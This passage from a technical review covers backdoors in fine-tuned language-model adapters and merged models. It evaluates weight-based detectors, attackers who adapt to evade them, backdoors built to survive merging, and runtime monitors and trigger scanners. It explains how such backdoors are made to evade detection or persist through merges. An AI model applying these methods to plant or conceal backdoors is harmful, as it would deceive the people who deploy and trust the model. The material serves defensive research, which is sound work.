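This failure also suggests that the detectors don't merely recognize training on toxic text. The training mixture included many other adapters whose backdoors produced toxic text after a different trigger. If toxic training text alone had been enough to detect those adapters, Z-PEFT should have detected the Alpaca adapters easily too.

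In PEFTGuard's tests on unseen triggers, the clean adapters all came from the familiar news task. Pitzalis and colleagues held out whole settings, but they set the threshold using the true number of poisoned adapters. These experiments therefore do not show how many false alarms a threshold chosen in advance would raise on clean adapters for unfamiliar tasks.

### The same problem in a larger competition

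Detectors for whole models have had similar trouble. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a US intelligence research programme in which teams submitted backdoor detectors and the organizers tested them on models withheld from the teams. After the second, third and fourth rounds, which used image classifiers, the organizers ran each round's detectors on the models from the other two. One team's third-round detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the second and fourth.

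Some teams' detectors generalized better as the competition went on. By the fourth round, another team had entries that also did well on second-round models and reasonably well on third-round ones. The teams had seen more kinds of model by then, which may explain the improvement. These detectors used various methods and examined image classifiers, so their results are only roughly comparable to those for language-model adapters.

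Reese and colleagues also conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models with a reference collection and becomes much less effective on large, complex ones. Lelle's weight signal also faded between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. But PEFTGuard remained accurate on a 13-billion-parameter model when it had been trained on the same attack, so model size may matter less when the defender already has examples of the attack.

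### Other ranks and adapter formats

Changing the adapters' rank reduced accuracy much less than changing the attack. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on rank-256 LoRA adapters and tested it on eight other ranks from 8 to 2,048, using the same attack. Accuracy was at least 98.7% at every rank except 2,048, where it was 96%. The original threshold still worked, unlike the threshold for Lelle's single statistic.

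Z-PEFT also transferred well between ranks. Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on all ranks but one and tested it on the one left out, again with the same attack. The AUC was at least 0.98 for every rank up to 1,024 and 0.96 for rank 2,048.

The detectors handled most adapter formats equally well, including QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a compressed base model; LoRA+, which uses different learning rates for the matrices A and B; and DoRA, which handles the size and direction of weights separately. They had more difficulty with AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training. PEFTGuard was trained only on LoRA adapters, while Z-PEFT was trained on every format except the one being tested.

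| Unfamiliar format | PEFTGuard, accuracy | PEFTGuard, AUC | Z-PEFT, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLoRA | 100% | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| LoRA+ | 99% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DoRA | 99% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AdaLoRA | 50% | 0.000 | 0.263 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score clean adapters higher than poisoned ones. At 0.263, the clean adapter scores higher in about 74% of pairs of one clean and one poisoned adapter, and at 0.000 it does so in every pair. Reversing PEFTGuard's scores would have separated the AdaLoRA adapters perfectly, so the weights still contained a strong signal.

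A user needs labelled AdaLoRA examples to know that the scores should be reversed, and could instead use those examples to train the detector. Both detectors classified AdaLoRA adapters perfectly after such training, so the weakness of the AdaLoRA backdoors, which worked on only 11% of triggered inputs, does not explain the reversal. Pitzalis and colleagues suggest that adjusting the rank gives AdaLoRA updates a different spectrum. A defender can recognize the format from the adapter's files and withhold a verdict until the detector has trained on it.

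Transferring a detector to a different base model is harder still. PEFTGuard needs a new classifier whenever the dimensions of its input change. Sun and colleagues mention that shrinking the inputs to a common size worked for models included in training, but they leave transfer to an unfamiliar base model for future work.

### Attackers who know the detector

Sun and colleagues also tested PEFTGuard against an informed attacker who had the same training adapters and settings and could build a copy of the detector. Such an attacker is plausible because PADBench is public. The researchers altered finished film-review adapters to pass the copy, then submitted them to the real detector.

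PEFTGuard flagged every adapter altered with random noise, even when the noise had reduced average accuracy on film reviews from 97% to 65%. Alterations aimed at the detector were more successful at evading detection. The table gives the results for seven of them, with the unaltered adapters in the first row.

| Share that passed PEFTGuard | Film-review accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
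| 0% (unaltered) | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| 16% | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| 21% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| 34% | 97.1% | 94.0% |
| 65% | 97.1% | 79.1% |
| 87% | 97.0% | 57.0% |
| 92% | 44.9% | 13.9% |
| 100% | 96.9% | 45.5% |

Sun and colleagues call PEFTGuard robust, arguing that evading it makes the model perform much worse. The figures only partly support this. The alteration that evaded detection 92% of the time left the adapter useless, with accuracy on film reviews below chance. But most of the other alterations in the table hardly affected that accuracy, so a user would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

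The alterations did more damage to the backdoor, but often left it partly working. The one that always passed the detector left a backdoor that worked on 45.5% of triggered inputs. Sun and colleagues count much weaker backdoors as a risk, so the detector failed by their own standard.

If the pass rates and attack success rates are averages over the same adapters, those that passed had an average attack success of at least about 68% in the row with a 65% pass rate, and at least 82% in the row with a 34% pass rate. These are worst-case figures, because the two rates are reported separately and the backdoors that no longer worked may have been mainly in adapters that passed. In the row with a 65% pass rate, average attack success was 20.9 percentage points short of 100%. If the whole shortfall came from the adapters that passed, their average attack success would be 1 − 0.209/0.65, or about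 68%.

Even low pass rates offer limited protection, because a publisher can test many adapters privately and release only one that passes. If each adapter independently had a 16% chance of passing, at least one of ten would pass about 83% of the time.

The experiment gives the attacker a lot of help. A defender could keep the detector's training collection private, which would make the detector harder to copy accurately, or retrain it on altered adapters. Sun and colleagues tested neither defence, and their results cover only film-review adapters for one base model.

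There is even less evidence for the other two detectors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not adapt to their detector, and Pitzalis and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains an adapter to match a benign one's spectral statistics. In a later attack study, *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), malicious adapters differed from their benign originals by less than 1% in overall size and rank statistics. The attack was not designed to produce this match, and the study did not run a trained detector on the adapters.

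## Merging experiments: when a backdoor fades and when it survives

A poisoned fine-tune may reach users only as part of a merged model. Whoever makes the merge chooses the other models and how much each one contributes, so the attacker cannot be sure how strong the poisoned update will be in the result. Merging could therefore disable an undetected backdoor, but it could also carry the backdoor into a model that is harder to inspect.

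### Why merging should weaken a backdoor

Take a classifier and define the score gap as the score of the attacker's label minus the score of the correct label. The model gives the attacker's answer when the gap is above zero. Suppose the gap is −3 without the trigger, and that in the poisoned model the trigger adds 8, which brings it to +5. If a merge gives the poisoned task vector a merge weight of λ, and the trigger's effect shrinks in proportion, then on triggered inputs

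gap = −3 + 8λ.

The trigger fails at a merge weight of 0.25, where the gap is −1, and works at 0.5, where the gap is +1. The gap crosses zero at 0.375, so the backdoor survives when the poisoned model is averaged with one other model, but not with two, which lowers its weight to 1/3. The gap varies between real inputs, so the attack success rate falls gradually as the merge weight shrinks.

The formula assumes that the model's outputs change linearly with its weights, and that the other models in the merge alter neither the −3 nor the 8. Neural networks are not linear, but models fine-tuned from the same base often come close. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, derive a limit on the error for two such models. If the merge takes a share α of one and 1 − α of the other, its output differs from the same mixture of their separate outputs by at most

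α(1 − α)Kd²/2,

where d is the distance between the two sets of weights and K is the greatest curvature of the output along the line between them. The factor α(1 − α) is 0.25 for an equal merge and 0.09 for a 10:90 merge. The linear assumption is therefore least safe for equal merges and for models that fine-tuning has moved far apart.

### Ordinary backdoors usually fade

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed merging models to remove backdoors. They trained five copies of BERT, a small language model, to judge film reviews, and poisoned 20% of each copy's training examples with a different kind of trigger. They then averaged each poisoned model with one clean model. In a second test, they averaged all six models, giving each backdoor a merge weight of one sixth. The table gives attack success rates.

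| Trigger | Poisoned model alone | Averaged with one clean model | All six models averaged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

Merging with one clean model left every backdoor working on at least a third of triggered inputs. Merging with five brought most of them close to the rate at which a clean model gives the attacker's answer by mistake. The 47.5% in the last row is only about six points above that baseline. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%.

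Merging weakened the backdoors even without a clean model. When Arora and colleagues averaged only the five poisoned models, attack success was at most about five points higher than with the clean model included. Each backdoor responded to its own trigger, so the other four models diluted it much as clean models would. Rank-8 LoRA adapters for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B gave similar results on the film reviews, with attack success between 3% and 39% after a six-way merge. The merging method made little difference. Average attack success on BERT was 23.1% with plain averaging and 22.8% with TIES, which removes small and conflicting changes before combining the rest.

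Whether a backdoor survives depends on the clean model's training data and on how long each model was trained, as well as on the merge weight. Arora and colleagues also merged the poisoned film-review models with clean models trained on other collections of reviews. At the same merge weight of one half, the inserted-sentence backdoor still worked 99.4% of the time when the clean model was trained on IMDB reviews, but only 23.9% of the time when it was trained on Amazon reviews. When a backdoored model trained for nine passes through its data was merged with a clean one trained for three, the attack success rate was 67.3%, well above the other combinations. This is likely because longer training makes the poisoned update larger relative to the clean model's, so it contributes more to the merged model even at equal weights.

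Merging the backdoored model with three clean models trained on other review collections cut attack success for the rare-word trigger to 13.1% and lowered accuracy by one or two points. But a user who combines only two or three models cannot count on this protection, and the publishers in these experiments had not tried to make their backdoors survive a merge.

### Backdoors prepared for merging

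*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack by a publisher who expects the poisoned model to be merged with others. The researchers merged six fine-tunes of CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions. Each fine-tune was for a different image-classification task, and one was poisoned. The attacker knew neither the other five models nor the merging method. The table gives attack success rates when the poisoned model's own task was CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes.

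| Attack | Before merging | After Task Arithmetic | After TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary attacks | 89% to 100% | 1% to 21% | 1% to 13% |
| BadMerging, aimed at the attacker's own task | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| BadMerging, aimed at another contributor's task | Not applicable | 96% | 90% |

The ordinary attacks faded, as Arora and colleagues would have predicted. BadMerging survived, with a success rate almost always above 90% across the other merging methods and target tasks. With eight models in the merge instead of six, the success rate was still 92.5% on the attacker's own task. The backdoored merge had an average accuracy of 76.4%, compared with 76.5% for a clean merge, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor.

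The last row shows a problem that does not arise with a single fine-tune. The attacker contributed a model for CIFAR-100, but the backdoor affected a different task, whose model came from an honest publisher. In one case the merged model labelled 99% of triggered traffic-sign images as stop signs. Checking only the poisoned model's advertised task would miss this.

The two sets of results are consistent because the attackers prepared for different merge weights. An ordinary attacker trains a backdoor to work in the poisoned model itself, where its merge weight is 1. Task Arithmetic usually gives each task vector a merge weight of about 0.3, and the backdoor was never trained to work at that weight. Zhang and colleagues' attacker prepared for every merge weight from 0 to 1, partly by exploiting a weakness that the base model already had.

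The toy example can show why this matters. Suppose that the trigger already adds 4 to the gap in the base model and that poisoning adds another 4. In the poisoned model the gap is +5, exactly as before. After a merge it is

gap = −3 + 4 + 4λ = 1 + 4λ,

which is +2 at a merge weight of 0.25 and stays positive even at 0. Merging dilutes the task vectors but keeps the base model at full strength, so it cannot dilute the part of the trigger's effect that comes from the base model. In practice the base model's weakness was not enough by itself. When Zhang and colleagues used it without the poisoned training, attack success on CIFAR-100 was 18% after Task Arithmetic and 52% after TIES.

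A backdoor can also survive merging when the attack was not designed for it. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, averaged six CLIP models, two of which contained backdoors from one such attack, TrojViT. The backdoors still worked on 86% of triggered inputs for one task and 100% for the other, even though each backdoored model had a merge weight of only one sixth. This may be because the triggers were already partly effective without poisoning. Clean models gave the attacker's answer on 42% and 24% of triggered inputs for these tasks.

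Yang and colleagues also saw attack success rise on SVHN, a task of reading house numbers, even though the model for that task was clean. The rate was 36% for the separate model and 73% after averaging. They attribute such increases to poisoned weights that several tasks share. But accuracy on SVHN also fell from 96% to 66%, and a weaker classifier is easier to mislead, so the backdoors may not account for the whole rise.

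Later attacks confirm that merging does not reliably remove backdoors. Zhu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 86% after merging for LoBAM, which uses LoRA. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes high success rates for Merge Hijacking, an attack on merged language models. BadTV showed that third-party task vectors can bring hidden behaviour into a merged model.

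### Treating the backdoor as a vector

*Backdoor Vectors* examines what survives merging by isolating the backdoor, subtracting the task vector of a clean fine-tune from that of a poisoned fine-tune for the same task. Adding increasing multiples of this backdoor vector to a clean CLIP model sharply raised attack success and left accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged. The subtraction therefore isolates the backdoor fairly well, at least in these image classifiers.

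The experiments compare two kinds of trigger. An injected trigger is a fixed pattern with no special effect on the base model, so it works only if a poisoned model has learned it. An inherent trigger exploits a weakness of the base model, as in BadMerging. The table gives attack success after merging one poisoned model with clean ones. In the first two rows, all the models perform the same task.

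| Merge | Injected trigger, CIFAR-100 | Inherent trigger, CIFAR-100 | Injected trigger, ImageNet-100 | Inherent trigger, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models, merge weight 0.1 | 0.2% | 27.3% | 0.3% | 84.0% |
| Six models, merge weight 0.2 | 0.3% | 34.9% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| Six models for different tasks, merge weight 0.2 | 2.0% | 99.9% | 0.7% | 99.9% |

Injected triggers almost disappeared in every merge. Inherent triggers survived best in merges of models for different tasks. Task vectors for different tasks point in nearly unrelated directions (Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.042), so the other models probably do little to counteract the trigger. Clean models for the same task all reinforce the correct answer. This may also have helped weaken the backdoors in Arora and colleagues' merges, which always combined models for the same task.

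The CIFAR-100 results for same-task merges in *Backdoor Vectors* disagree with those of Zhang and colleagues, who report attack success above 90% in such merges. *Backdoor Vectors* averages its results over five target labels, with a standard deviation of 12 to 15 percentage points, so testing a single label could overstate or understate attack success.

Inherent triggers also worked in merges of only clean models. They weakened as more models for the same task were merged, but stayed effective when the models had different tasks. An attacker could exploit such a trigger without contributing a model. Weight comparison would not detect the problem, because every weight difference would come from clean fine-tuning. As with a backdoored base model, subtracting the base weights removes the part that makes the trigger work.

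Adding one backdoor vector can also strengthen another backdoor, an effect the paper calls backdoor transfer. Transfer was strong between attacks that differed only in the random seed or the trigger's position in the image, and weaker between attacks with different target labels or tasks. Adding the vector of an injected trigger strengthened an inherent one, but not the reverse.

The backdoor vectors of inherent triggers were also similar to one another, with average cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.72 on three image datasets, compared with 0.39 to 0.47 for injected triggers and 0.54 to 0.56 for whole task vectors trained on the same task. Part of this similarity could come from subtracting the same clean model from each backdoored one. If three clean training runs end equally far from the base model and are equally similar to one another, subtracting the third from each of the other two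 gives two vectors with a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. So when two backdoor vectors share a clean model, only a value well above 0.5 is good evidence that the backdoors are alike.

An attacker can use the same arithmetic to combine several backdoor vectors into a stronger one. In the ten-model merges, this raised the success rate of inherent triggers from 27% to 97% on CIFAR-100 and from 84% to almost 100% on ImageNet-100. Injected triggers, which had barely worked before, reached 100% in the six-model merges, while accuracy fell by about half a point among models for the same task and somewhat more than a point among models for different tasks. So a trigger that gets no help from the base model can still survive if the attacker makes its effect strong enough for the expected merge weight.

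The paper also tests subtraction as a defence. The defender trains a backdoor with a simple known trigger, such as a white square, computes its vector and subtracts a fraction of it from the merge. If backdoor vectors are alike, this should weaken an unknown backdoor too. In the ten-model merges, subtraction cut attack success from 27% to 21% on CIFAR-100 and from 84% to 67% on ImageNet-100, and accuracy fell by less than half a point. It did little against the combined vectors, leaving attack success at 95% and almost 100%. These results all come from CLIP-type image models, and the paper leaves open whether they apply to language models.

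### What defences cost in accuracy

Yang and colleagues designed a defence that removes suspicious weight changes during merging. It learns two masks, which select weights to return to their base-model values. One mask covers changes that make the tasks interfere with one another, and the other covers changes linked to a backdoor. Since the defender does not know the trigger, the method searches for a small alteration of the input that misleads the model and uses it in place of the trigger. It masks the weights that respond most to this alteration. The method adjusts the two masks in turn, because resetting more of the suspicious weights also removes some of what the models learned. It needs unlabelled images from each task, but not the training data or any knowledge of which model is poisoned.

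The feature-space method of Zhu and colleagues adds something to the merge instead. It trains an extra task vector that counteracts backdoors and mixes it with the merged one:

θ(new) = θ(base) + (1 − α)τ(merged) + ατ(anti-backdoor).

To train this vector, the method divides the merged model's features (the numbers it computes internally for an image) into a part that determines the correct label and a part that should not affect it. It then searches for disturbances of the second part, on the theory that a trigger acts there, and trains the vector so that the model still gives the correct label despite them. It does this along the whole path between the merged model and the new one, so that the defence doesn't depend on one exact value of α. The defender needs a general set of images, and Zhu and colleagues used 10,000.

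The table compares both methods with the subtraction defence. Yang and colleagues' figures are based on the merging method that was most accurate without a backdoor defence.

| Defence and test | Attack success, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-aware subspace, two of six models poisoned | 71% and 64% | 85.9% and 85.2% |
| Safety-aware subspace, four of six models poisoned | 45% and 34% | 86.6% and 85.9% |
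| Feature-space method against BadMerging | 98% and 0.5% | 63.6% and 58.7% |
| Feature-space method against LoBAM | 86% and 4% | 58.4% and 54.5% |
| Vector subtraction against BadMerging, tested by Zhu and colleagues | 98% and 64% | 63.6% and 42.9% |

The subspace method takes little compute but can leave a backdoor largely intact. With two poisoned models, attack success on one of the affected tasks fell to 43%, about the same as for a clean model, but the other backdoor still worked 86% of the time. When Yang and colleagues added a clean model for each poisoned task, average attack success over all six tasks fell to 24.5%, compared with 24.8% for separate clean models. A user who can find a second model for the same task from an independent publisher may therefore get more protection than the masks provide alone.

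The feature-space method almost eliminated the backdoors, but against BadMerging it also lowered accuracy by an average of about five points. Accuracy fell by 16.5 points on satellite images and almost 10 on traffic signs, but by less than 3 on each of the other four tasks. A merge made for satellite images or traffic signs might no longer be worth using.

Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew their method. Attack success after the defence was 2.4%, and accuracy fell from 62.7% to 57.1%. Compared with the original attacker, this one raised attack success from 10% to 32% against one competing defence and from 4% to 18% against another. The results for Zhu and colleagues' defence are encouraging, although they designed both the defence and the attack on it.

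Vector subtraction lowered accuracy by about 21 points in Zhu and colleagues' test, but by less than half a point in the main results of the paper that introduced it. That paper merged ten models for one task, while Zhu and colleagues merged six for different tasks. Models for the same task may be able to make up for whatever the subtraction damages. In a mixed merge, each skill depends mostly on one model, so the small loss in the original paper may not carry over.

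### Harm that appears only after merging

In the experiments so far, the poisoned model misbehaved before merging, so a good enough test of that model could have found the backdoor. Two studies of language models describe attacks that defeat such a test. Li and colleagues report that their attack, TrojanMerge, produced pairs of models that each mostly refused harmful requests but, once merged, gave harmful responses to as many as 85.4% of them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models*, found that a single model can pass backdoor checks yet make a merge with benign models unsafe when a trigger is present.

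Li and colleagues describe the separate models as about as safe as the originals, but their figures only partly support this. One Llama 2 model went from 3.1% harmful responses before the attack to 26.3% after it, and one Llama 3 model from 1.0% to 23.3%. A user who compared these models with the unaltered versions would have had reason for suspicion, but one who tested only the altered versions might not, since one of the unaltered Mistral models already gave harmful responses 25% of the time.

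Anyone who publishes or deploys a merge should therefore test both the merged model and its parents, because safe parents can produce an unsafe merge. Testing only the merge can miss a backdoor in a parent, since a backdoor that fails at a merge weight of 0.25 may work at 0.5 in another merge. For the same reason, the merge should be tested again whenever the merge weights change. An ordinary set of harmful requests was enough to expose the TrojanMerge models, whose behaviour does not depend on a trigger. It would not expose the merges that Chen and colleagues describe unless the requests happened to include the trigger.

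### What a merge does to weight comparison

Subtracting the base model from a merge gives the sum of the scaled task vectors, which makes a poisoned update harder to detect even if the backdoor still works. Suppose a detector's score averages in the same way as the weights, and that poisoning shifts the score of a single fine-tune by s standard deviations. Averaging n independent models, one of them poisoned, divides the shift by n but the spread of honest scores only by √n, so the shift falls to s/√n standard deviations. With s = 2 and four models, the shift falls to 1, and the AUC drops from 0.92 to 0.76 if scores are normally distributed.

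Spectral statistics don't average as neatly, but they also lose information in a merge. The update in the earlier example has singular values of 4, 1, 1 and 1, and the largest is 57% of the total. If we average it with an honest update whose singular values are 2, 2, 2 and 1, and the two have no directions in common, the result has singular values of 2, 1, 1, 1 and four of 0.5. The largest is now 29% of the total, the same as for the honest update alone. Merging also raises the rank. Five rank-16 adapters can produce an update of rank 80, so a detector calibrated on single rank-16 adapters would be applied to a kind of update it wasn't calibrated for, even if every contributor were honest.

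If all the parents of a merge are public, a user can subtract the base model from each one and examine the task vectors separately, at full strength. They can also check whether anything else went into the merge. Suppose parent A changes three weights by 2, 0 and 1, and parent B changes them by 0, 3 and 1. A merge that differs from the base by 1, 1.5 and 1 is half of A plus half of B. If the third number were 1.4, no weighted sum of the two parents would fit, so something undeclared must have contributed. Real models have billions of weights and a merge has only a few unknown coefficients, so this test is strict, apart from rounding. Methods such as TIES and DARE alter the task vectors before adding them, so the user has to repeat the declared merge and compare the results instead.

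If one parent is missing, the user can estimate the merge weights of the known parents, subtract their contributions and examine what remains. This works well when the missing model was trained for a different task. Suppose the merge is half of a known task vector and half of a missing one of the same length. If their cosine similarity is 0.042, fitting the known vector to the merge gives a weight of 0.52, close to the correct 0.5. If the two models were trained on the same task and the similarity is about 0.55, the estimated weight is 0.78. Subtracting the known parent's estimated contribution then also removes much of the missing parent's update, possibly including part of the backdoor, so the remainder no longer reliably shows what the missing parent added.

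If none of a merge's parents are known, weight comparison cannot separate their contributions. A change of 6 in one weight could be 1 + 5 or 2 + 4, and the same is true of every other weight. A defender could look for splits that resemble typical fine-tunes, but many splits would produce the same sum.

Even separating a merged model perfectly only recovers its parents. A user who knows all the parents can undo the dilution caused by merging, but then has to judge each one as an ordinary fine-tune, usually without a clean version of the same fine-tune to compare it with.

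## Running the model, reading its internal changes and cleaning it

Weight statistics measure how much fine-tuning changed a model, but not what the changes do. Running the model can show their effects directly, but the defender doesn't know the trigger, and most inputs will not contain it.

### Testing an adapter with many prefixes

Lelle put short phrases, one at a time, in front of prompts that the security filter should have labelled as injections. The attack rate of a prefix is the share of these prompts that the filter then labelled as harmless. Two measures summarize the rates for each adapter:

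gap = highest attack rate − average attack rate;
mean = average attack rate over all prefixes.

Suppose a defender tests 20 prefixes. If one of them works 60% of the time and the others never do, the mean is only 3%, but the gap between the highest rate and the mean is 57 percentage points. If all 20 work 60% of the time, the mean is 60% but the gap is zero. The gap is better at finding a backdoor that responds to one phrase, and the mean is better at finding one that responds to many.

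Lelle calibrated both measures on the four clean and 30 poisoned Qwen 2.5 1.5B adapters from the weight experiments, setting the thresholds just high enough that the clean adapters passed. The trigger was a citation of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards.

| Prefixes in the test | Poisoned adapters flagged by the gap | Poisoned adapters flagged by the mean |
|---|---|---|
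| All 21, including the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the trigger but with other RFC citations | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, without any RFC citation | 25 of 30 (83%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |

The adapters missed in the last row were all trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few for a reliable backdoor. As with the weight statistics, four clean adapters are too few to establish a low false positive rate.

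Prompt tests respond to the backdoor itself. An adapter trained on five poisoned examples had no working backdoor, and its gap of 1.6 points was about the same as a clean adapter's, although its weight statistic was above the clean limit. Without RFC prefixes, six poisoned adapters went undetected by at least one prompt measure, but the weight statistic detected all six. It could not have done this at 7B, where its signal had nearly disappeared.

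The gap threshold of 2.5 points, set on the 1.5B adapters, also separated poisoned from clean in a small set of Qwen 2.5 7B adapters. The six poisoned ones had gaps of 38 to 85 points, and the only clean one had a gap of 1.6. But the test prefixes still included other RFC citations, so the test does not show whether recall would stay above 80% at 7B if no prefix resembled the trigger.

### Why other RFC citations worked but ISO citations did not

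Lelle trained one adapter on 50 poisoned examples that all cited the same section of one RFC. Citations of other RFCs triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, and 90% of the time when they named no section. Citations of ISO standards and similar documents triggered it only 17% of the time, even when they had the same structure.

The model had learned to recognize the token "RFC" followed by a number, not technical citations in general. Both rules fitted the poisoned examples. Training favours whatever separates those examples from the clean ones, and one rare token was enough to separate them. The data didn't require the model to treat an ISO citation the same way.

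Lelle cannot yet explain why a model learns to respond to one token in the trigger and not another. Llama 3.2 1B, trained with the same trigger, learned to respond to the first word of that trigger, "per". In the two Llama adapters with strong backdoors, prefixes starting with those letters activated the backdoor 84% and 90% of the time, while other prefixes did so 6% and 10% of the time. Even a meaningless phrase beginning with "perfunctory" worked, because the tokenizer splits that word into pieces, the first of which is "per". A list of prefixes that comes close to the trigger for one base model may therefore miss it for another.

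The gap measure failed on a second trigger, a longer phrase made mostly of common words. The three adapters poisoned with it had an average attack success of 79%. They also responded to close variants of the phrase, but hardly at all to anything else. When the list contained no variants, the poisoned adapters had gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, and a clean adapter had a gap of 2.9. The mean worked somewhat better, at 0.4% for the clean adapter and between 0.8% and 1.9% for the poisoned ones. The earlier threshold of 0.8% flagged two of the three poisoned adapters.

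With the full list of 45 prefixes, the clean adapter's gap was 3.1 points, so the original 2.5-point threshold would have raised a false alarm. A longer list gives more chances for one prefix to score high by accident, so a defender who adds prefixes to cover more triggers has to recalibrate the threshold.

This kind of test also requires the defender to know which wrong answer to count. That is easy for a security filter, where the dangerous mistake is letting an injection through. A chatbot's backdoor might insert an advertisement or a flaw in a program, and a test that counts only harmful answers would miss it.

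### What ordinary text reveals about the training data

A defender can learn something about the training data without guessing a trigger. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. They compared activations, the numbers that a model computes internally for each token. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated

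δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

in the model's middle layer. They then used one tool to translate δ into related tokens. They also added a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it answered ordinary prompts, which pushed the answers toward the subject of the fine-tuning data. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on nothing but number sequences. Its δ translated into tokens such as "cat" and "kitty".

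The experiments covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, a GPT-5 agent received the activation results and could send five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned version. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models but got most of the details right for only 30%. An agent without the activation results identified the broad purpose for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

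Each of these models had learned one narrow thing, such as a set of false facts. Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces came from overfitting to this uniform data, so they mixed in ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning samples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agents no longer reliably identified the subject. In some models the added text also made the false facts harder to learn. Fine-tuning on broad chat data left little or no trace.

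The method is therefore unlikely to expose a backdoor in a useful fine-tune, where the poison may be only a few percent of the data. A backdoor also has little effect on text without the trigger, so δ would mostly reflect the advertised task. The method could still help a user check the publisher's description. If an adapter offered for medical questions has a δ full of share-trading terms, the user has reason to investigate.

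### Monitoring the model while it runs

A defender who cannot find the trigger in advance can wait for it to appear in use. Zhong and Raghunathan use the weight difference to decide what to monitor. Their method, WeightWatch, takes two matrices from each layer, the attention output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix, and finds the 20 strongest output directions of ΔW for each. It then works as follows:

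1. Run the model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
2. In use, flag an input if any token's activation falls outside the recorded range for any direction.
3. Widen the range to include the new value.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more conversations. If n conversations come from the same source, the chance that the last one sets a new minimum or maximum for a given direction is about 2/n. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so the bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 conversations. The actual rate can be much lower, since one unusual conversation may put many directions out of range at once.

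In eight of nine combinations of training method and trigger type, WeightWatch flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered responses. It raised false alarms on at most 0.7% of ordinary conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan's summary gives the same detection range for all nine combinations, but their detailed results show only 67% for one LoRA backdoor. They attribute this to trigger words that were common in the calibration conversations, and they got a much better result with different words. Calibration had probably set the monitor to count the effects of the common words as normal.

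The same directions can help a user audit a model before deployment. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million recorded conversations through each of three public chat models and read those that produced the most extreme values along these directions. They found signs of training on emoji, mathematics and prompts for an image generator. But such an audit cannot find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains its trigger.

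Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, address a user who wants to use an adapter without first deciding whether it is poisoned. The adapter's matrix A compresses each token's activation into a few numbers, and LoRAScan looks for sudden spikes in their size. For each matrix that the adapter changes, it calculates

s = M × ln(1 + M/m),

where M is the largest size at any token in the prompt and m is the average. If M is 2 and m is 1, s is about 2.2. If one token raises M to 4 while m stays near 1, s rises to about 6.4. The score is therefore highest when a spike is both large and confined to a few tokens.

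LoRAScan needs 40 ordinary prompts for calibration but no examples of triggers. It monitors the 5% of places where s varies least on those prompts, averages their standardized scores, and rejects any prompt whose average is unusually high. In a test on 75 backdoored adapters for five base models, it rejected 98.5% of prompts with a trigger and 3.4% of clean ones. Detection fell to 81% when it monitored every place and to 55% when it monitored a random 5%. The check added about 30 milliseconds per prompt.

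If the scores of clean prompts followed a normal distribution, the threshold would have rejected only about 0.1% of them, but the actual rate was more than 30 times higher. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, LoRAScan would reject roughly 340 clean prompts for each triggered one. A rejection is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, though this error rate might be acceptable for a chatbot, where the user can rephrase a request. Obidov and Guo did not test adapters without backdoors, so the false alarm rate on those is unknown. They also did not test an informed attacker.

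### Recovering the trigger

Some scanners try to reconstruct the trigger itself, which would give a defender much clearer evidence than an unusual score. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe one that Microsoft developed. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists the signs it uses:

- When the trigger is present, the model's attention to it hardly depends on the rest of the prompt. Its output also becomes unusually predictable if the backdoor has a fixed response.
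- Backdoored models tend to memorize poisoned examples and can reproduce parts of them, including the trigger, when prompted with special formatting tokens.
- Incomplete or altered versions of a trigger often work too, so a search does not have to find the exact phrase.

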